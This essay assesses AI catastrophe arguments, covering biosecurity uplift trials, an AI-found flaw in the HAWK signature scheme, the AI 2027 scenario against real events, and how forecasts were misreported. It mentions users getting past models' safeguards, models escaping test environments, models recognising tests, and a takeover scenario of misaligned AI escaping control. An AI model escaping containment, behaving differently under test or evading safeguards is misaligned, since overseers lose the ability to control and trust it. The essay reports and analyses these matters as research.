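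Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. According to Transformer, Kelly responded that China was running a propaganda campaign to stop Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. If officials see every call for restraint as a Chinese tactic, evidence about the danger of losing control of AI will have little effect on them.

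Xiao also describes a danger that neither side usually includes in its scenarios. An AI system might malfunction in a way that looks like a deliberate attack, and the other country might have very little time to find out what happened before it responds. Mistrust makes such a misreading more likely, so a government that races should weigh this risk along with the risk of losing control.

Chinese scientists do not agree on what AGI requires either. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, think true AGI needs a body and must interact with the physical world. An American agency that looked only for giant data centres might therefore miss a Chinese AGI project built around robots, or might mistake an ordinary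 cloud-computing centre for evidence of a race to AGI.

Xiao's essay is better evidence of how the American story sounds in Beijing than of what Chinese companies and officials plan to do. It contains no figures on Chinese spending or computing power, and a Chinese analyst has an obvious reason to prefer cooperation to export controls. But its proposals don't require much trust. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and instead suggests expert exchanges on safety testing, a common vocabulary for risks, joint or parallel exercises on system failures, and a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. Even Vance could accept a hotline, since it would not oblige America to pause.

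## How the scenarios compare with tests and events

A government choosing between two possible catastrophes needs to know how likely each one is, and by December 2026 it had some evidence. Researchers had tested parts of the bioweapon scenario with volunteers, and the first 20 months of *AI 2027* could be compared with events. The evidence is better on what beginners can do in a laboratory than on what experts can do, and there is hardly any on superintelligence, which nobody has built.

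### RAND's red teams

For AI to help a terrorist cause an epidemic, someone has to want to do it, plan the attack, get the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen, and the disease then has to spread. Researchers can't test the whole sequence, so they test one step at a time.

The best-known early test used AI models from the summer of 2023. RAND gave twelve teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Each team played one of four roles, such as a doomsday cult. For each role, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI chatbot. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an average score of 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.64). None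 of the plans was good enough to use.

The exercise had only four internet-only teams, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so it could have missed a modest benefit from AI. The make-up of a team seems to have mattered more than the chatbot. RAND added a team skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored highest of all, but the team relied mainly on scientific papers. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that nobody should treat the result as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues themselves warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

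Those models are long out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher on a later trial.

### Beginners at a computer and at a bench

Two studies from February 2026 tested what such scores mean for a beginner. Both used models from about mid-2025, but their results differed greatly.

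Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with access to large language models (LLMs) were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the beginners, and only ten of the 57 took the written and multiple-choice tests. Still, the effect is large, and the models often did even better on their own. About 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting risky information past the models' safeguards.

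*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. A random half had the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

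AI may still have helped. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, more people in the AI group got through. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes it better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

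The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. A chatbot can explain how healthy cells look, but a beginner may learn this faster from a video. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Beginners also can't easily tell when an AI's answer is wrong. Two in five of the AI users never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so people with more practice might have got more help from the same models.

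### Trained biologists

People who already know some biology need less help, so they may be the greater worry. Before making Mythos Preview available to selected companies, Anthropic tested such people in a trial described in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the work fail. The twelve who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for ten who used an earlier model, and none of them produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

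In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophe. Graders found technical gaps in even the best of their plans, whereas experts consistently wrote largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model mostly multiplies the skill people already have, which is more reassuring about beginners than about experts.

The trials were small, with only six people in the internet-only group, and the company was testing its own product. Within months, it was also less sure of its conclusion. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic still judged that the model could not do enough to help people create new kinds of biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

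| Study | Link it tested | Links it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Planning an attack | Laboratory work and everything after it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finding and using knowledge on a computer | Hands-on work, materials, release |
| Hong and colleagues | Separate laboratory tasks, done by beginners | Planning, materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks, release |
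| Anthropic | Written protocols and plans by trained biologists | Carrying them out |

None of these studies tested experts using AI in a laboratory, which is the case that would probably worry a government most. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, so a trial in which people chat with a model may miss part of the help available to them.

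### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasters can consider the whole chain of events, although they test none of it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

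The institute then surveyed 77 other forecasters about Active Site's trial. Their median for a very similar event was again 0.3 percent, although the earlier answers might suggest a figure close to 1.5 percent. The two panels were different, so the comparison is imperfect. Forecasters may have come to think less of such tests, or people may change their minds less after seeing a result than they predicted they would.

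The second panel also expected AI to help much more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median predictions that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, made the most accurate. Of the 65 panel members who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent.

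The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. The middle half of the panel's first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Forecasters have few past cases to work from. Mouton and colleagues count 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the typical one killed nobody. The forecasts also include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so even an accurate forecast would not show the risk from terrorism alone.

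*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), attempts such an estimate in six stages, from the number of possible attackers to the number of deaths. It models a case in which AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on rare, very successful attacks.

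The 2025 forecasts are more useful for comparing remedies. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Experts whose risk estimates differ 200-fold can still agree that these measures would remove most of the increase in risk from AI.

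### Hacking and code-breaking

Tests of hacking can be more realistic than tests of biology, because a model that finds an unknown flaw in a real operating system has found something a criminal could use. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019 and thinks Anthropic had much stronger grounds. OpenAI did not know what its model might do, whereas Mythos would have given any customer ways into almost every major program.

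Anthropic has since sold the same underlying models as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and restricted access. A report from IntuitionLabs quotes the company as limiting Mythos 5.1 to "a small set of vetted organizations". By November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

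These limits make the original warning harder to check. A quiet few months could mean that the limits prevented the chaos a general release would have caused, or that the danger was exaggerated.

A result from July 2026 is easier to assess. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and proposed as an American standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

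HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had used it to protect anything, so the attack harmed no one and probably prevented harm later. The attack is strong evidence that AI can find weaknesses that experts miss. To cause a catastrophe this way, someone would need to find a weakness in a system that people rely on and exploit it before anyone could replace the system.

Evidence of actual harm is thinner. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses to show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. This shows that the attackers find AI useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

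Companies have also reported misuse that doesn't involve hacking. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian group used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian group published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but its AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. These campaigns did real harm but fell far short of a worst case. OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects on its own systems, so its reports don't cover people who download and run open models themselves.

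### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* puts dates on its events, so readers can check them. Its authors published their own grades for 2026 after releasing *AI 2040* in July.

| Date in the story | Event | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of programming | Very close, in the authors' view |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | No sign of it when the authors graded the story |
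| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index of capability, and six to 12 by Amodei's estimate |
| 2026 | The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Doubtful, because the authors think current AI agents could get past OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences |
| Early 2027 | China steals the best agent's weights | Not yet due |
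| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | Not yet due |

The Chinese entry matters most for the race argument. Aschenbrenner's theory would lead one to expect a national effort to gather computing power, but the writers who included one in their scenario accept that they would probably have heard about it by now if it were happening.

The authors estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. In the story, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after the story's publication. At the estimated speeds, it would take 37 to 47 months, arriving between spring 2028 and early 2029. At 75 percent, the authors would expect an "automated coder" by mid-2027, which they define as an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it.

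That is a good record for a story that many readers took for science fiction, but the authors chose the measures and graded the predictions themselves. Some of the measures also give conflicting results. Their least accurate prediction was about public attention to AI, which barely changed in the survey they had chosen, though they are now unsure whether it was the right survey. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the story began, which makes progress since then look slower compared with their original numbers.

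The events of 2025 and 2026 test the half of the scenario that was easier to predict, because the team could mostly extend existing trends. Someone could predict every test score of 2026 correctly and still be wrong about whether an AI will turn against its makers.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 partly resemble the model in the later plot that could break into servers. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. When a model goes too far during a hacking test, it shows ability and a failure of containment, but not that the model wants power, which the race ending requires.

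### Faster than most people expected

The timeline in *AI 2027* was slightly too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent in September.

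These underestimates weaken the hype critique's claim that AI's promoters routinely exaggerate what it will be able to do. They lend less support to the catastrophe scenarios, because revenue and mathematics scores don't measure harm. In Active Site's trial, forecasters expected too much, and the superforecasters who did so badly on Todd's count did best. Perhaps AI improves faster than people expect at tasks a computer can check, while work with hands and materials changes more slowly. Two sets of forecasts are too few to be sure, but if the pattern holds, the early stages of a capability scenario are more believable than the laboratory work in a misuse scenario.

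The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence for this loop comes from inside Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, an outside group with access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

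A doubling in the speed of progress is still far from an intelligence explosion. The speed could double once and then level off because the remaining work needs more chips or better judgment. AI also does best on well-specified tasks. METR's estimate covers a single company, and outsiders cannot fully check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

How much AI speeds up the people who build it is also hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the gain in their own coding at about fourfold. An earlier METR experiment found a gain of only 4 to 20 percent, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's own estimate was twofold. In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging such gains. The November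 estimate deserves more weight than the surveys because it relies on how fast the models improved and not only on how productive their makers felt.

### How much to learn from a quiet year

Evidence that one model can't help attackers is weak evidence about the next model. Mouton and colleagues found no benefit from the chatbots of 2023, but three years later Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help serious attackers. Good trials are also slow. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. METR proposes a fresh trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, which makes a reassuring result on those tests weaker evidence of safety.

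The absence of a catastrophe is another kind of evidence, and how much it is worth depends on the claim. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in N each year but is quite unsure of the figure. After n years without one, a simple form of Bayes' rule gives:

new estimate = 1 ÷ (N + n)

The rule assumes that the true risk is the same every year and that the person starts with a wide spread of possible risks that average one in N (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and N − 1). N is 100 for an estimate of 1 percent and 5 for an estimate of 20 percent.

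| | Estimate of 1% a year | Estimate of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of five quiet years if the estimate is right | 95% | 33% |
| New estimate after five quiet years | 0.95% | 10% |
| New estimate after ten quiet years | 0.91% | 6.7% |

Five quiet years should halve the higher estimate and leave the lower one almost unchanged. Someone more confident in the original figure should revise it even less. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly, so five uneventful years could leave it almost unchanged, whether or not it was well founded. The same is true of the forecasts of an epidemic, which are mostly lower still. Critics who point out that nothing terrible has happened since ChatGPT have a fair argument against predictions of catastrophe within a year or two, but hardly any against these estimates.

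The risk changes from year to year. If each generation of models is more dangerous than the last, the years that weaker models got through without a catastrophe are less reassuring than the rule suggests. They are almost no evidence against the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the danger begins only when AI is close to superintelligence, because both believers and sceptics expect the earlier years to pass without a takeover. Anyone who wants to use the lack of a catastrophe as evidence has to say in advance which abilities would make one likely, and then see what happens once models have them.

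## What happens to the authors' stated doubts

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put 2027 in the title of their scenario but explained in a footnote on its front page that they expected AGI somewhat later. They have revised their forecasts every few months since. By January 2026, newspapers in several countries had reported that a leading expert had moved back his predicted date for the end of the world.

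### Forecasts that moved both ways

The fullest record of the changes is AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In these forecasts, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the predicted event has a 50% chance of happening.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
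|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

The April 2026 dates are approximate. They are the previous dates minus a year and a half, which is how far both medians had moved according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

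Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the group revised its forecasts again in November, giving AGI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A forecaster at the top of that range has a median of 2027 or earlier, so after 19 months of revisions at least one of them was back at the year in the scenario's title.

The delays of 2025 are small compared with how far both forecasts had moved in the other direction in earlier years. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by the time *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, although the 2018 figure is a guess based on his 30 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. The news in January 2026 covered the one period in which both men became less alarmed.

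A few judgements can move these dates a long way. One of the group's methods uses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had thought an AI would need to manage three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, but he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

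In a simplified example, an AI can handle one-hour tasks and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three-year tasks takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one-year tasks takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. Together, the two changes of opinion bring the date forward by more than two years.

In August AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace them once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in METR's experiment, it would take 33 months. The group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values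 that confirmed what it already believed, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing.

The same update changed what the forecasts mean. Some members had been predicting when AGI would arrive, and others when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Now all of them predict when it would arrive without a deliberate slowdown, so a treaty that delayed AGI to 2040 would not prove them wrong. A newspaper that leaves out this condition will misreport their forecasts.

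Tadepalli thinks the November forecast is too early. The group based it partly on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, which is evidence that AI is helping with AI research. But METR did not study whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon match experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect. People who expect AGI late usually doubt that it will.

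### The most likely year and the middle year

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the team's modal (single most likely) year, and the members' medians were later. These views are consistent, though easy to misread as contradictory. The invented figures below show how someone could have held both in April 2025.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
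| 2028 | 17% | 51% |
| 2029 | 10% | 61% |
| 2030 | 8% | 69% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2028, the year in which the running total of these chances passes 50 percent. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at almost two to one against AGI arriving by the end of it.

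One measure can also change without the other. If the forecaster shifts ten percentage points from the first row to the last, the median moves from 2028 to 2029 and the mode stays at 2027. A reporter who compared the old mode with the new median would find a two-year delay, although the median moved by only one year.

The group's website caused further trouble by displaying a third number, the date its model produces when each of the many uncertain inputs is set to its median. That date can differ from the median forecast. For example, if AGI requires two consecutive steps, each equally likely to take one, two or six years, the median for each step is two years, so the run with median inputs gives four. But the median total is seven years, because five of the nine equally likely combinations include a six-year step and therefore take at least seven years.

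### How the news reported the delay

The January articles followed an update to this model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

The Guardian's story, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, contrasts the scenario's 2027 with a "new horizon" of 2034 for superintelligence, a gap of seven years. In the group's own figures for AGI, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

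The group lists three kinds of error in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's output, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
- The same four papers attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs.

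The group accepts some of the blame because it had not made its old medians or its new modal year easy to find. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. The Guardian's story also gave a careful reader the necessary information, since it quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication.

Inc's article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) makes the worst mistake. According to a blog's copy, it opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, humanity is still alive then, and it dies out three years later in one ending and survives in the other.

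Retellings of the Guardian's story in other languages lost different parts of it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from Romania, keeps the caveat that 2027 was only the most likely year, but moves the killing from mid-2030 to the mid-2030s. The Croatian site tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* also keeps the caveat in its text, under a headline about a man who warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then changed his mind. Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, also Croatian, drops the caveat and has a headline stating that he predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027.

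The correction had little visible effect on later writers. In October 2026, nearly nine months after the correction appeared, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, and by then he had twice updated his median to an earlier date.

Writers who know the subject well shorten these forecasts, as hurried journalists do. Tadepalli gives the full range of 35 to 65 percent but sums it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence next year, a few paragraphs after giving Kokotajlo's view as a chance of more than 50 percent before 2029. A single year is easier to repeat than a probability spread over several years.

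### The quarrel over the title

The argument about the title began in November 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a retraction. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry because he felt he had been misled. Marcus thought that Washington had based its AI policy on a fantasy and that much now needed to be reconsidered.

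The team replied that it had never been confident about 2027. As evidence, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote from the front page at publication, where the team said that its median was later than the scenario and that the story depicts "something like our mode". On 22 November the team added a paragraph to the foreword saying so more plainly.

Krishnan's complaint was still reasonable. Officials mostly learn about a document like this from its title, a podcast or a colleague's summary, none of which includes the footnote. But a policy that made sense only if AGI arrived in 2027 would have been a bad one even by the team's own estimate, which was that AGI would more likely than not arrive later.

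When the scenario came out, Marcus wrote that it had perhaps "some very small probability" of happening exactly as described, which is true of any detailed account of the future. In November he also forecast that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". He gave no probability and expressed less doubt than the people he was criticising. The term ends in January 2029, and a year after Marcus's forecast Ege Erdil, the sceptic in Patel's debate, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent.

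The team chose the title through an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his earlier scenario about 2026. He has since said that, of his top three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no year in it, would have been better than the chosen title. He thought changing the name afterwards would be a lot of trouble just to repeat what the team had been saying from the beginning, but wondered whether they should do it anyway. Lifland has defended building a story around the most likely year as long as the authors say so.

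A title with a year in it probably helped the scenario spread, and people who expect a danger soon have a good reason to say so even if they think it less than 50 percent likely by that date. But if 2027 ends without AGI, many people will conclude that the whole argument was wrong, including the parts that never depended on the date.

### Two endings with the same date

The team gave many signs of doubt. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures" and ask readers to argue with it. Scott Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asks there whether the team really thinks things will move this fast and answers "Sort of no". He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about one chance in five that events move at least that quickly.

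This is unusually frank for a launch announcement, but the front page also calls the scenario the team's "best guess" and lists predictive accuracy as its goal. A reader needs to know the difference between a mode and a median to see how a best guess can also be faster than four-fifths of the possibilities. Alexander also admits that the team kept the earlier date partly to avoid the trouble of changing it, a reason the scenario's foreword leaves out.

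The second ending was the most visible sign of doubt, and Lifland has said that the team wrote it partly to express that doubt. It shows readers that catastrophe isn't certain, but it doesn't express doubt about the date, because the two endings diverge only after AI has automated AI research in 2027. A second story in which AI research stalls until 2033 would have expressed the doubts about timing better. The team later considered writing an "AI 2032" around Lifland's forecast.

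Presenting two endings can also suggest that they are equally likely. The team thought the race ending more likely, but readers can't tell that from two buttons of the same size.

Month-by-month narration also makes doubt hard to express. A sentence such as "China steals the weights in early 2027" leaves no room for a probability, and adding "perhaps" to every sentence would lose the readers that the story form was meant to attract. The team instead put its numbers in a side panel and appendices, and its later revisions on a blog. Readers who look for this information can find it, but people who retell the scenario usually start from the story.

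### Improbable stories about probable events

The chance of a whole story is the product of the chances of its steps:

P(story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The table shows how quickly the result falls as a story gets longer.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
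| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" matter because the events may be connected. If ten events are each estimated separately at 80 percent, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero to 80 percent. It is 80 percent if they always happen together, as they might if they shared a single cause. A critic who multiplies separate estimates for events connected in this way will make a story look less likely than it is.

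An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with a biological weapon. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the result "overdetermined" by then, because misaligned systems are already running everything and could have used another method.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 30 percent chance of coming to control the economy and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of killing nearly everyone. The chance of that outcome is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. If a biological weapon is the method one time in four, the chance of that version is about 5 percent. If the story also includes ten background details, such as a leaked memo and a committee vote, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance of the complete story falls to about 0.6 percent. The outcome is about 37 times as likely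 as the complete story, and getting a detail of the leak wrong does not make the outcome less likely.

This defence applies only to details that other routes don't need. Every version of the race ending requires AI to become far more capable than people, to have aims that conflict with theirs and to escape their control. If there are five such steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the outcome has at most a 33 percent chance, however many weapons the AI can choose from. There are also many routes to good or merely disappointing outcomes, so listing only the routes to disaster does not show how likely disaster is.

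A useful critic of *AI 2027* would therefore ignore the committee's vote and challenge a step that every version of the scenario requires. Tadepalli does this when he questions whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else.

### What experiments on readers have found

People often find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is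 a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second.

The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made an unlikely event easier to believe. *AI 2027* does something similar by giving a month and a motive for a theft that readers might otherwise never have considered.

Researchers have repeated the paper's most famous problem many times. It describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the original, 85 percent of 142 students wrongly chose the second. The size of the error depends on the wording. In a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler, the share of participants who made it fell from 91 to 22 percent when they were asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. However, Chandrashekar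 and colleagues (2021) found in a replication that asking for frequencies does not reliably remove the error. The question about Poland is closer to an AI scenario, but most of the replications concern Linda.

Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked some people before the 1976 presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In a second experiment, people who had imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to expect the team to be invited to a major bowl game.

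Later studies support the general effect, though they tested other events and were not direct replications. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some householders in Arizona to imagine themselves using cable television and gave others the same information without asking them to imagine it. About 47 percent of the first group later subscribed, against about 20 percent of the second. But Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

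Because of that limit, scenario writers can fairly reply that if people underestimate dangers they can't picture, a vivid story may correct a mistake instead of creating one. The experiments can't show whether *AI 2027* corrects a mistake or creates one, because that depends on the true probability of the dangers it describes.

Telling readers that a story is invented seems to do surprisingly little to reduce its influence on their beliefs. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) report four experiments with 698 people in total. The main story was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed in it held more beliefs consistent with it, for instance about how closely such patients should be supervised. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no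 difference. The story had less effect when instructions kept readers from becoming absorbed.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled 37 tests of how stories change beliefs, with 7,376 participants. The average correlation was small but real, at 0.17, and fictional stories were not clearly less persuasive than true ones. An opening statement that an essay is a scenario and not a prediction, like the one in Citrini Research's 2026 essay about an economic crisis, may therefore affect readers' beliefs less than its authors hope.

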